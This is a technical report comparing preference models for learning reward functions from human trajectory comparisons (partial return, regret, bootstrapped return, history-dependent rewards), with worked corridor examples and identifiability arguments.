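# Regret, partial return and history-dependent reward as explanations of human trajectory comparisons

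## What can a person be judging when choosing between two trajectory segments?

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a machine a task through comparisons. A person watches two short clips of behaviour, say of a simulated robot trying to walk, and picks the better one. From many such choices, an algorithm estimates a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and a second algorithm trains an agent to collect as much of that reward as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and Atari players from clips one to two seconds long. Chatbot developers later adopted a version of it called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

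Inferring a reward function from people's choices requires an assumption about how they choose. This assumption is called a preference model, and it gives the probability that a person prefers one clip to another under a given reward function. In the most common model, the person adds up the rewards within each clip and is more likely to prefer the clip with the larger total. People often choose otherwise. Their reward for a step may depend on earlier steps, so that no sum of history-independent rewards matches their choices. Or the reward may not depend on earlier steps, and the person may be judging how far the behaviour fell short of what was possible, or where it leads. The two explanations can predict the same choices, and both can be true of one person.

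### The task and its vocabulary

The standard description of a task is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and lands in a next state s′. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function r(s, a, s′) gives a number for the step. "Markov" means that both functions depend only on the current step, not on earlier ones. A discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less. The formulas below set γ = 1, so all rewards count equally, and assume the task has a terminal state after which every reward is zero.

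The return is the sum of rewards from some point to the end of the task. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal value V*(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy. Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is zero when the action is optimal and negative otherwise.

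A segment σ is a short sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, …, aₙ₋₁, sₙ), like that shown in a clip. Segments usually start and stop in the middle of a task. Those that Christiano and colleagues showed to people generally began in different states, so one clip could start with a robot already upright and the other with a robot lying down. The models differ in large part over how a person judges a better starting state and a task left unfinished at the end of a clip.

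### From a number to a choice

Most preference models have two parts. One is a single number f(σ) for each segment, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call the segment statistic. The other is a rule that turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp f(σ₁) / [exp f(σ₁) + exp f(σ₂)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp f(σ₁) gives the shorter form

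P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(f(σ₁) − f(σ₂)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Statisticians call this rule the Bradley–Terry model, and psychologists and economists call it the Luce–Shepard choice rule. When two segments score equally, it gives each a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A segment that scores 2 higher than the other has a 0.88 probability, and one that scores 4 higher has a 0.98 probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning.

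The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two statistics, so adding a constant to both changes nothing. Multiplying every reward by ten keeps the ranking of segments the same but makes the predicted choices almost certain, so the size of a learned reward partly reflects how consistent the person was. Some versions add another source of noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the probability of either choice at 0.95.

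The dispute is about f. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare models that share the logistic rule and differ in the segment statistic alone.

### Four segment statistics

Partial return is the sum of the rewards within the segment:

f(σ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to n − 1.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare segments by partial return, and most later work did the same. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a model between partial return and regret, says that most existing work still assumes partial return.

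*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenged the assumption that people choose between segments based only on the reward collected inside them. In one example, two cars are near a brick wall. The first is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. The second was about to crash but escapes with a scrape, so it loses some reward. Partial return favours the first car, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would favour the second. The same problem arises in tasks where the reward stays constant until the end, such as chess or football, because any two mid-game segments have equal partial returns whatever happens in them.

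Their alternative is regret, the amount by which the actions in the segment fall short of optimal ones:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

The segment statistic is negated regret, so a segment with lower regret is more likely to be chosen. An optimal segment has a regret of zero, and any other segment has more. Knox and colleagues tested the model on human choices, and the results favoured it. By definition, though, the model makes the strong assumption that the judge can tell good actions from bad ones. Knox and colleagues concede that this will hold less well where the judge has little expertise.

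When every action has a certain outcome, regret takes another form. Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is then just the reward of the step plus V*(sₜ₊₁). In the sum over the segment each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and what survives is

regret(σ) = V*(s₀) − [Σ rₜ + V*(sₙ)].

Negate this and the result is the change in expected return:

f(σ) = Σ rₜ + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀).

A person may be judging the reward the agent collected during a segment plus the change in its expected future return. With deterministic transitions, this sum equals negated regret, and the early experiments could not distinguish the two. With stochastic transitions they can differ, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat them as distinct models.

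A lottery ticket shows how regret differs from change in expected return. Suppose the ticket costs 1 and pays 10 with probability 0.05, and the alternative is to keep the money, with value 0. Buying has an expected return of −0.5, so its regret is 0.5 whether the ticket wins or loses. The change in expected return is +9 if the ticket wins and −1 if it loses. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either the decision, which regret measures, or its outcome, which change in expected return measures, depending on their training and on how the interface words the question.

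Bootstrapped return comes from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*:

f(σ) = Σ rₜ + V(sₙ).

Bootstrapped return leaves out the start state. V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, and it may be wrong. If V is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to partial return. If V is the optimal value V*, it becomes the "expected return" model that Knox and colleagues had tried in an appendix, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses this form. With V = V*, bootstrapped return and change in expected return can predict different choices only when the two segments have different start states, because a shared start value cancels.

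All three alternatives to partial return are forward-looking judgements that use reward the segment does not contain. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge text this way too, imagining how unfinished pieces of reasoning are likely to end when they compare them. The idea matters little in ordinary chatbot training, where, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, a segment is usually a single step and the models are effectively the same.

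A result from Christiano and colleagues is weaker evidence that people's choices include anticipated reward than Marklund and Van Roy suggest. They cite it because the learned reward functions seemed to credit behaviour that typically comes before high reward. But the result came from 1,400 synthetic labels, which a program produced by comparing the actual rewards in the two clips, so any anticipation in the learned reward did not come from forward-looking judgement.

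### A corridor

A corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5 with the exit at 5, illustrates the differences. The agent moves one cell left or right per step, except in cell 0, where it can only move right. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit. The best policy is to always move right, so V*(s) = −(5 − s), which is −4 in cell 1, −3 in cell 2 and −2 in cell 3.

Segment R goes from cell 1 through 2 to 3, and segment L goes from cell 3 through 2 to 1. Each has two steps and a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that a person will choose R with probability 0.5. That prediction seems wrong for anyone who knows where the exit is.

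Both steps of R are optimal, so its regret is 0. The first step of L has a reward of −1 and leads to a cell worth −3, so Q* is −4 where V* was −2. The second step has Q* = −5 where V* was −3. Each step falls short by 2, so the regret of L is 4, and R is preferred with probability logistic(4) = 0.98. Change in expected return gives the same probability, since R scores −2 − 2 + 4 = 0 and L scores −2 − 4 + 2 = −4.

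Bootstrapped return with correct values gives −2 − 2 = −4 for R and −2 − 4 = −6 for L, so the probability of choosing R is 0.88. This is lower than the 0.98 under regret because a judge using regret penalizes L for starting closer to the exit and losing that advantage, while a judge using bootstrapped return ignores where each segment began. The difference between 0.88 and 0.98 in a single comparison means little, though. If the reward per step is −2 instead of −1, the bootstrapped returns differ by 4 and the probability is 0.98 again.

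Suppose an experimenter shows this pair to many people and 98% choose R. Regret would explain this result, but so would a reward that depends on the previous step, held by people who never think about the exit. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that a leftward step right after another leftward step gives −5. R then totals −2 and L totals −1 − 5 = −6. The difference of 4 gives a predicted probability of 0.98 that a person chooses R.

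A third account, which needs neither memory nor foresight, is that the person adds up a reward of 0 for each step to the right and −2 for each step to the left. R then totals 0 and L totals −4, so the prediction is again 0.98. These rewards equal the optimal advantages of the two actions in the corridor. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same figures (partial returns of −2 each, regrets of 4 and 0) and writes both models as one formula, in which the segment statistic is a sum of some function g over single steps. The formula is the partial return model if g is the reward, and the regret model if g is the optimal advantage. The person's choices constrain g but don't show which of the two it is. The term "per-step score" covers any such g and leaves open whether the score is what the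 person actually wants.

### Memory and foresight are separate questions

The repeated-step penalty is a simple case of a history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, define such rewards through a hidden state h that accumulates as the person watches:

f(σ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

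The function δ updates the memory after each step. In the corridor, h can count consecutive leftward steps, starting at 0 and returning to 0 after a step to the right. The reward is −5 for a step that brings h to 2 or more, and −1 otherwise. Early and colleagues suggest that h can represent either a fact about the world that the state description omits, such as whether the agent has picked up the key to a treasure, or a fact about the observer, whose response to each new event depends on what they have already seen.

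Christiano and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that a reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations, and in their Atari experiments they let it depend on the preceding four. In *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), the reward at each step depends on all steps of the segment so far. Each reward also has a weight that depends on the entire segment, including later steps, so a single moment can largely determine which segment is preferred. Nothing after the end of the segment affects the weight. If every weight is 1 and the reward depends only on the current step, the model reduces to partial return.

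Whether such models describe people is an empirical question. By definition, whether the reward depends on history is independent of whether the judge considers the future, so there are four combinations. Regret can be defined even when the reward depends on history. Adding h to the state makes the reward Markov again, because the enlarged state contains everything the reward depends on, and optimal values and regret then exist for pairs (s, h).

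| | Judge considers only the segment | Judge also considers the future |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward without memory** | Partial return (Christiano and colleagues) | Regret and change in expected return (Knox and colleagues); bootstrapped return (Marklund and Van Roy) |
| **Reward with memory** | Sum of history-dependent rewards (Early and colleagues); weighted sum (Kim and colleagues) | Any forward-looking statistic, computed on the state together with the memory |

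In the corridor example, the table's bottom right cell describes a person who has the repeated-step penalty and judges by regret. The best plan is still to walk right, so the values are unchanged. The first step of L falls short by 2, as before. The second step now has a reward of −5 and leads to a cell worth −4, for a total of −9. The best available total is −3, so this step falls short by 6. The regret of L is therefore 8, and the probability of choosing R is 0.9997. If the scale of the reward is unknown, this probability would also be hard to distinguish from 0.98 using one pair of segments.

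A second corridor helps distinguish the accounts. It mirrors the first, with the exit at cell 0 and the dead end at cell 5. Each step still gives a reward of −1, so V*(s) = −s. Segments R and L pass through the same cells as before, but L now heads for the exit.

| Account of the choice | P(R preferred), exit at 5 | P(R preferred), exit at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, −1 per step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
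| Regret, or change in expected return | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Bootstrapped return, correct values | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Sum with repeated-left penalty | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sum of 0 for right, −2 for left | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The forward-looking judgements reverse when the exit moves, while the judgements under the last two accounts stay the same. This contrast holds only if the person's reward is the same in both corridors. Someone who assigns a new reward to the mirrored corridor, with −2 for right and 0 for left, can reproduce the reversal without assuming any foresight.

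## When does judging by regret look like a history-dependent reward?

In the corridor, as in any fixed task where the model has access to the full state, summing some memoryless per-step score reproduces every choice that regret produces, so regret by itself does not look like a history-dependent reward. It starts to look like one when the researcher restricts the score, when the state omits something the person is using, or when the person gives the starting point less weight than it has in regret.

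### A free score absorbs regret

The argument starts from the formula in which Knox and colleagues combine partial return and regret:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(Σ g(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over σ₁ − Σ g(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over σ₂)

The per-step score g is the reward under partial return and the optimal advantage under regret. Suppose we fit g without knowing which of the two applies, using a separate adjustable number for each state and action. While the layout, the rewards and the exit stay the same, A*(s, a) is also a single number for each state and action, so the fitted table can match it exactly. The table then gives the same predictions as the regret model for every pair of segments. If the comparisons follow regret, these predictions are the true probabilities, so a model with memory cannot improve on them. The same result holds for any choice rule, logistic or not, that uses only the two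 segment statistics.

Knox and colleagues published the formula and point out that a learner that assumes partial return will approximate A* if people judge by regret. They do not discuss memory, so the conclusion about memory and the exceptions to it are this report's deductions from their formulas.

Change in expected return works the same way, with a score that also depends on the next state:

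g(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

When these scores are added up over a segment, the values of the states in the middle cancel, as they did for regret, and the total is Σ rₜ + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀). The values still cancel when outcomes are random, because the sum includes only states that the agent actually visited. However, the score must then depend on the outcome as well as the state and action. In the earlier example, buying the lottery ticket scores +9 if it wins and −1 if it loses, even though the state and action are the same.

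The cancellation also holds when a person's value estimates are wrong, as long as they stay fixed. Someone who always wrongly believes that cell 2 is a bad place to be has a fixed estimate V(s) in place of V*(s). Replacing V* with V in the score reproduces that person's choices.

*SP3O* describes an evaluator who prefers a segment that approaches the goal to one that moves away from it, even though the average distance to the goal is the same in both. The paper argues that partial return may miss this difference. Partial return does miss it if the reward is the distance to the goal, but a learner that can assign any reward to any step will score approaching steps higher than retreating ones.

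So with unlimited data, if a model with memory predicts better than a free memoryless score in a fixed, fully observed task, regret cannot be the reason. The delivery task in which Knox and colleagues collected human choices in 2022 is a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, so a complete table of scores would have up to 400 entries, and the dataset had only 1,812 choices. With so little data per entry, a smaller model could predict new choices better than the full table just because its estimates are less noisy, whether or not it has memory.

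### Fixed rewards and too few features

A researcher may fix the rewards instead of fitting them freely. In the delivery task, participants learned what each event was worth, such as a gain of $50 for reaching the destination and a loss of $50 for hitting a sheep. When Knox and colleagues compared how well partial return and regret predicted the choices, they kept these values and fitted only an overall scale. This was sensible because freely fitted rewards could let partial return match regret's predictions. But with the rewards fixed, choices based on regret will appear as errors in the partial return model, and adding a memory term to that model could remove some of them. The improvement would look like evidence of a history-dependent reward, even though the researchers had taught participants a Markov reward.

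Suppose that in the corridor the learner can adjust only a constant reward c per step. Segment R (cells 1, 2, 3) and segment L (cells 3, 2, 1) both total 2c, so the predicted probability of choosing R is 0.5 whatever c is. If 98% of people choose R, no value of c can explain their choices. Log loss, a standard measure of fit, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. The constant-reward model has a log loss of 0.69, the same as guessing, while the regret model has a log loss of 0.09.

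The same thing happens when a learner estimates the rewards but has too few features. For the delivery task, Knox and colleagues described each step with six numbers, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. The task's rewards come from the road surface, coins, roadblocks, sheep and the destination. Two moves along plain white road therefore look the same to the learner, even if they differ clearly in regret because one brings the van closer to the destination and the other takes it further away.

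For small discrete tasks, Knox and colleagues mention the remedy of creating one feature for every combination of state, action and next state. This gives the free score described above. They consider this undesirable because the learner can no longer generalize from one road cell to another, so it needs more data, and the resulting reward does not carry over to a new map.

Adding memory to the reward does not adequately replace the missing features. The penalty for repeated leftward steps predicts that people will choose R over L, but it cannot distinguish between two single-step segments, one from cell 1 to cell 2 and the other from cell 3 to cell 2. Their regrets are 0 and 2, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first, which moves towards the exit, with probability 0.88. The penalty applies only to segments with at least two steps, so the predicted probability with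 the penalty is 0.5. Scoring each rightward step 0 and each leftward step −2 predicts both choices correctly without memory.

This affects how much we can conclude from a sequence model's success. Such a model usually receives the full states and actions as well as the history, so if it beats a reward built from six features, the improvement may come entirely from the states and actions. The fair comparison is with a memoryless model that receives the same states and actions.

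### One score for two exits

Researchers often want one reward function to work in more than one place. In 2022, for instance, Knox and colleagues took rewards learned from human choices on one delivery map and tested them on 100 others. A true reward can still apply on a new map, but an advantage generally can't, because it depends on the map's layout.

The original corridor has its exit at cell 5, and the mirrored corridor has its exit at cell 0. Each step still gives a reward of −1. Moving from cell 2 to cell 3 is optimal in the original corridor, so its advantage is 0. In the mirrored corridor, the same move gives −1 and leads to a cell with value −3, for a total of −4. Moving toward the exit from cell 2 would have given −2, so the advantage of moving to cell 3 is −2. If the researcher pools the choices from both corridors and describes the state by cell number alone, the table's single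 entry for this move has to be both 0 and −2.

Memory does not always help. If the data contain only choices between R and L, and each clip is identical in both corridors, a model that uses only the clips cannot capture that people prefer R in one corridor and L in the other. With equal numbers of choices from each corridor, it can do no better than chance (0.5).

Longer clips can show where the exit is. Suppose both clips in the original corridor start at the dead end, cell 0, and walk to cell 2, where one continues to cell 3 and the other turns back to cell 1. In the mirrored corridor, where the dead end is cell 5, both clips start at cell 5 and walk to cell 2, where one continues to cell 1 and the other turns back to cell 3. In each pair, the clip that continues has zero regret and the other has a regret of 2, so a person judging by regret has a 0.88 probability of picking the clip that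 continues in both corridors.

If the score is memoryless and depends only on cell numbers, everything before the last step cancels within each pair, leaving the score of moving from 2 to 3 minus the score of moving from 2 to 1. To match the choices, this difference has to be +2 in the original corridor and −2 in the mirrored one. With equal numbers of choices from each, the best compromise is 0, so the model again predicts the choices no better than chance, with a log loss of 0.69.

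A model with memory can do much better because it can infer the exit from the earlier steps. If an agent walks out of cell 0, then cell 0 is not the exit, and the same is true of cell 5. On these pairs, it is enough to subtract 2 whenever a step reverses the one before it. This simple rule predicts 0.88 for both pairs and lowers the log loss to 0.37, the lowest any model can achieve.

These people dislike long walks, and turning back makes the walk longer. The fitted model represents this as a penalty for changing direction, so someone inspecting it might wrongly conclude that people value persistence. Adding the exit's position to the state exposes the mistake, because the table then has separate entries for the two corridors and the penalty becomes unnecessary. The regret model fits both corridors without separate entries, using a single reward of −1 per step, provided that the learner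 recalculates V* for each exit.

### Speed, missing coins and the clock

Speed, like the exit, is information that a person can use and a model can lack. In the example of the car near the brick wall, how bad it is to keep driving depends on the car's speed. If the model's state contains only the car's position, the same action from the same position can be harmless or disastrous. Two successive positions reveal the speed, so a model that also receives the previous position will predict better. The four-observation rewards that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari can supply this kind of information whether or not people's reward depends on history.

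Missing information can also make the reward itself depend on history. In the delivery task, the state is just the van's location, which is sufficient because coins stay on the map after the van collects them. If coins vanished, the van's location would no longer determine the reward for entering a cell. A model based on location would then need memory to estimate both the reward and the future value correctly. If adding memory improved the model's predictions, the improvement would not show whether memory had corrected the reward or the future value. Adding a list of the remaining coins to the state would correct both.

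A time limit creates a similar problem. Suppose reaching the exit at cell 5 pays 10, steps are free, and the task stops after a fixed number of steps. The agent is in cell 3 and steps left. The cost of that mistake depends on the clock:

| Steps left before the move | Advantage of stepping left from cell 3 |
|---|---|
| 4 or more | 0, because the agent can still reach the exit |
| 2 or 3 | −10, because the agent could have reached it and now cannot |
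| 1 | 0, because the exit was already out of reach |

No single score for this step covers all three rows. If every clip starts at the beginning of an episode, the number of steps so far gives the time left, so a model that counts steps will outperform one that doesn't. The count is less useful for clips from the middle of an episode. In both cases, a score that includes the time left doesn't need any memory of earlier steps.

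Discounting makes the order of events matter. In the version of regret that Knox and colleagues give for discounted tasks, the advantage of step t has weight γᵗ, so a mistake counts for less the later it comes in the clip. In the original corridor, a loop through cells 1, 2, 1 contains the same two steps as a loop through cells 2, 1, 2, but in the opposite order. Any memoryless score gives the two loops equal totals if the learner adds up the steps without discounting. Undiscounted regret is also equal, at 2 for each loop.

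With γ = 0.9, stepping left from cell 2 is a mistake with an advantage of about −1.39. The loop that starts in cell 2 begins with this step, so its regret is 1.39. In the loop that starts in cell 1, the mistake comes one step later, so the regret is discounted to 1.25. A person judging by discounted regret picks the loop with the later mistake with probability 0.53. A learner can reproduce this small departure from 0.5 by giving the memoryless score the same discount weights.

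The weights may be hard to choose, though. Knox and colleagues cite work in psychology and economics to doubt that people discount exponentially, and they mention hyperbolic discounting as one popular alternative. They describe their own advice on the subject as speculative. If a learner uses the wrong weights, a model that tracks each step's position in the clip could correct the error, and the correction could look like a human preference for certain sequences.

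### When the starting point gets less than full weight

All the misfits so far come from what the researcher assumed or left out. A misfit can also come from the judgement itself, even in a fixed task with a complete state and a free score, if people care about where a clip ends but pay less attention to where it started. There is some reason to expect this, because when Knox and colleagues fitted separate weights to human choices, the start value got only about half the weight of the partial return.

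Let w be the weight of the start value, with full weight on everything else. The segment statistic is then

Σ rₜ + V*(sₙ) − w V*(s₀) = Σ [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)] + (1 − w) V*(s₀).

The sum on the right is the per-step score for change in expected return. The term after it depends only on the first state of the clip and is zero if w = 1. If w = 0, the statistic is bootstrapped return with correct values, and this term equals the whole start value.

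No per-step score can reproduce this term, because the two loops contain the same steps and every such score gives them equal totals. With w = 0 and no discounting, the loop that starts and ends in cell 1 scores −2 − 4 = −6, and the loop that starts and ends in cell 2 scores −2 − 3 = −5. The person picks the loop at cell 2, which is closer to the exit, with probability 0.73. With w = 0.5 the probability is 0.62. A memoryless model predicts 0.5 in both cases, however much data it is fitted to.

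To remove the misfit, the model only needs to remember whether a step is the first in its clip. For w = 0, it scores the first step as r + V*(s′) and later steps as r + V*(s′) − V*(s). Moving from cell 2 to cell 1 then scores −5 at the start of a clip and −2 anywhere else. Taken literally, this reward depends on history, but the difference between −5 and −2 depends on where the researcher cut the video, not on anything in the corridor.

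The leftover term arises because the start and end values have different weights, not because either weight is below 1. If a person gives both half weight, the score r + 0.5 V*(s′) − 0.5 V*(s) adds up correctly and there is no leftover term.

The design of the comparisons also determines whether the term matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show for regret that the start value cancels when both segments begin in the same state, and the same is true for any weight w. The term is also harmless in one-step segments, because the score for that step can include the value of its starting state. It can cause the most trouble when segments are longer and begin in different states.

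Many datasets compare segments that start in different places. *SP3O* is designed to allow this, and its preference model adds an estimate of future reward at the end of each segment but subtracts nothing for the start. If people judge that way, a memoryless reward model trained on such pairs will generally fit poorly even when the reward is Markov.

How much people ignore the starting point is an empirical question. In the conference version of their paper on optimal advantage, Knox and colleagues illustrate the role of the start with two segments that have equal partial returns and end in the same cell but begin in different cells. Only one consists of optimal moves, and they expect readers to prefer it. A person who judged by bootstrapped return would have no preference.

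## What can comparisons reveal about the reward under each assumption?

Even if an experimenter could collect unlimited comparisons and knew exactly how the person judged them, several different rewards might explain every choice. This ambiguity matters less if the agent stays in the task where the person made the comparisons, since it then needs only the right optimal policies. To act well on a new map, it also needs the reward that made those policies optimal.

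Knox and colleagues define identifiability in terms of optimal policies. They suppose that a preference model generates choices from a hidden reward and discount factor, and that every possible pair of segments of some fixed length appears infinitely many times. The learner knows the preference model and picks any reward and discount factor that fit the choices as well as possible. The preference model is identifiable if, for every task and segment length, the learner always ends up with the same set of optimal policies as the hidden reward, even if the learned reward differs from the hidden one.

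### Why regret passes

The proof for regret relies on one property: a segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal.

With unlimited data, a best-fitting reward gives the same choice probabilities as the hidden reward for every pair of segments. Under the regret model, the segment with less regret is always chosen with probability above 0.5, so the two rewards must rank all segments in the same order. Regret can't fall below zero, and an optimal policy produces a zero-regret segment from any state, so the optimal segments are those tied for first in the ranking, and they are the same under both rewards. An action is optimal in a state exactly when some optimal segment contains it there, so the two rewards also have the same optimal actions and therefore the same optimal policies.

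In the corridor with its exit at cell 5, the top-ranked two-step segments are the four that start at cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 and move only right. Together they include the rightward step from every cell the agent can occupy. Any reward that made a leftward step optimal would change which segments rank highest.

The proof uses only the order of the segments, so it holds for the logistic rule, many other kinds of noise, and a person who never makes a mistake. But the learner only recovers what the judge already knows about which actions are best. Knox and colleagues call this part of their work normative because it concerns which way of choosing would be most informative if people could adopt it.

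The last step of the proof also needs a condition when γ = 1. Suppose that reaching the exit gives a reward of 10, all other steps give 0, and there is no time limit. Stepping left doesn't reduce the return the agent can still get, because it can always come back, so every segment has zero regret. Every segment also has zero regret if all rewards are 0, so the two reward functions predict the same choices. But an agent that wanders forever is optimal only under the second, because under the first it misses the 10, so the theorem fails. A discount factor below 1 or a negative reward for each step fixes this, because delay then reduces the return.

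### Noiseless choices by partial return

Partial return fails the same test in several situations, including when the person always picks the segment with the larger total reward.

Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can play safe, for a reward of 0, or gamble. The gamble wins a prize half the time and loses 10 the other half. With a prize of 11 the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so gambling is optimal. With a prize of 9 it is worth −0.5, and playing safe is optimal. The task has three possible segments, each one step long:

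| Segment | Partial return, prize 11 | Partial return, prize 9 | Regret, prize 11 | Regret, prize 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 11 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Play safe | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gamble and lose | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.5 |

A noiseless judge using partial return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whatever the prize, so no number of these comparisons can show whether gambling is a good idea. A judge using regret gives winning and losing the same score, and whether that score is higher than the score for playing safe depends on the prize.

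Accounting for expected future return is not enough to avoid the problem. Change in expected return gives the three segments scores of 10.5, −0.5 and −10.5 when the prize is 11, and 9, 0 and −10 when it is 9, so their order stays the same. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this. Regret helps because it measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck.

Logistic noise also solves the problem with the gamble, because it makes the frequency of mistakes depend on the size of the difference. A judge using partial return would pick the safe segment over the winning one about once in 60,000 choices if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. These frequencies could be distinguished with unlimited data, but not with the 1,812 choices in the delivery dataset. This solution also depends on the exact form of the noise. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability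 in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that logistic noise carries information about the sizes of rewards and that many other kinds of noise would not.

Another remedy is to have people compare lotteries over whole trajectories, such as choosing between a guaranteed safe outcome and an even chance of winning or losing. If they choose by expected return, their choices determine how large the prize is relative to the loss. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless choices of this kind determine the reward except for changes that don't affect which policies are optimal.

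Even when nothing happens by chance, noiseless comparisons based on partial return can fail to reveal which behavior is best. Suppose an agent at a fork can end the task immediately with a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour to the same end with a reward of −1 per step. The detour is better because it totals −2. If each detour step gave −6 instead, the detour would total −12 and ending immediately would be better. But a judge who compares single steps would rank a detour step above the immediate ending in both cases, since −1 and −6 are both greater than −10.

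This failure disappears if segments can have different lengths, because people can then compare the whole detour with the one-step ending. Longer segments of equal length can fix this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a longer detour that brings the failure back for any fixed length. Allowing different lengths doesn't help with the gamble, where the decision and its outcome fit in one step.

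### A constant added to every reward

Logistic noise doesn't fully resolve the detour example either. Noisy single-step comparisons show that a detour step is worth 9 more than the direct ending, but rewards of −1 and −10 fit this difference, and so do −10 and −19. With the second pair, the two-step detour totals −20, so the direct ending is better again.

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c times the number of steps to a segment's partial return. When both segments have the same length, the additions cancel and the predicted choice stays the same, with or without noise. The optimal policy can still change if episodes vary in length. In the corridor, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step makes the agent stay forever instead of hurrying to the exit.

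If every episode lasts equally long, the constant adds the same amount to every trajectory from a given state, so it doesn't change how they rank. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that the same condition applies when researchers infer rewards from behaviour instead of comparisons.

Comparisons between segments of different lengths reveal the constant. Suppose a person compares the step from cell 1 to cell 2 with the two-step walk from cell 1 to cell 3. If the reward is −1 per step, the shorter segment has the larger total and the person chooses it with probability 0.73, compared with 0.27 if the reward is +1 per step.

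Knox and colleagues suggest getting the same information from segments of equal length by letting some run past the end of the task and fixing the reward after the end at 0. A two-step segment that exits on its first step then totals −1, while one that stays in the corridor totals −2. Knox therefore limits the failure, in the lecture slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, to pairs of equal length without steps after the end of the task. Fixing that reward at 0 assumes that people assign no value to what happens after the task, which may be wrong if finishing frees the agent for other useful work. Skalse and colleagues make the same assumption, since they treat a terminal state as one in which the agent stays forever and collects no reward.

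The constant is not a problem under regret because a constant that changes the optimal policy also changes which segments have zero regret. At +1 per step with γ = 0.9, staying in the corridor forever is worth 10 and leaving from cell 4 is worth 1, so the step through the exit has a regret of 9, compared with 0 at −1 per step.

### An unknown discount factor

The discount factor affects a segment's partial return only from the second step on. With one-step segments, it doesn't affect the choices, although it can still affect which policy is optimal.

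Suppose an agent can take a reward of 2 and end the task, or wait one step and then receive 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, waiting is worth 1.5, so the agent should take the 2. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 2.7, so it should wait. One-step comparisons by partial return can establish that the three steps have rewards of 2, 0 and 3, but they can't show which plan the person would want. A judge using regret takes the discount factor into account even when comparing single steps, and prefers taking the 2 with probability 0.62 if γ = 0.5 and waiting with probability 0.67 if γ = 0.9.

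This failure disappears if the learner knows the discount factor, as Skalse and colleagues assume throughout. Two-step segments would also remove it in this example, because they contain both plans from start to finish.

Comparisons don't reveal the regret judge's discount factor either. If the learner uses the optimal advantage A* as a reward, the best available reward in every state is 0, so every state has an optimal value of 0. Future rewards then contribute nothing to the advantages, and the one-step regrets are the same for every discount factor. The learner can recover the right policy for the task without learning how patient the person is.

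### Which assumption determines more of the reward?

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) states that the regret model has more desirable identifiability properties than partial return. This is true for identifying optimal policies under Knox and colleagues' definition. But partial return can be better for recovering the reward itself if the choices follow the logistic rule with a known amount of noise.

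The logistic rule can be inverted. If p is the probability of choosing σ₁ over σ₂, then

f(σ₁) − f(σ₂) = log [p / (1 − p)].

Under partial return, one-step comparisons therefore give the difference between any two rewards, which fixes the reward up to a constant. Skalse and colleagues remove the constant by letting people compare a single step with an empty segment, whose total is 0. It's hard to imagine a person judging an empty segment, but without discounting, comparing a segment with the same segment plus one more step works just as well, because the totals differ by the reward of the extra step. Together, all such comparisons determine every reward except those for steps that can't occur in the task.

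Comparing longer segments of equal length can reveal less about the reward than comparing single steps. In the corridor, every two-step segment has one step out of an odd cell and one out of an even cell. If steps out of odd cells have a reward of 0 and steps out of even cells have a reward of −2, every two-step segment totals −2. The total is the same when every step has a reward of −1, so two-step comparisons can't distinguish the two rewards.

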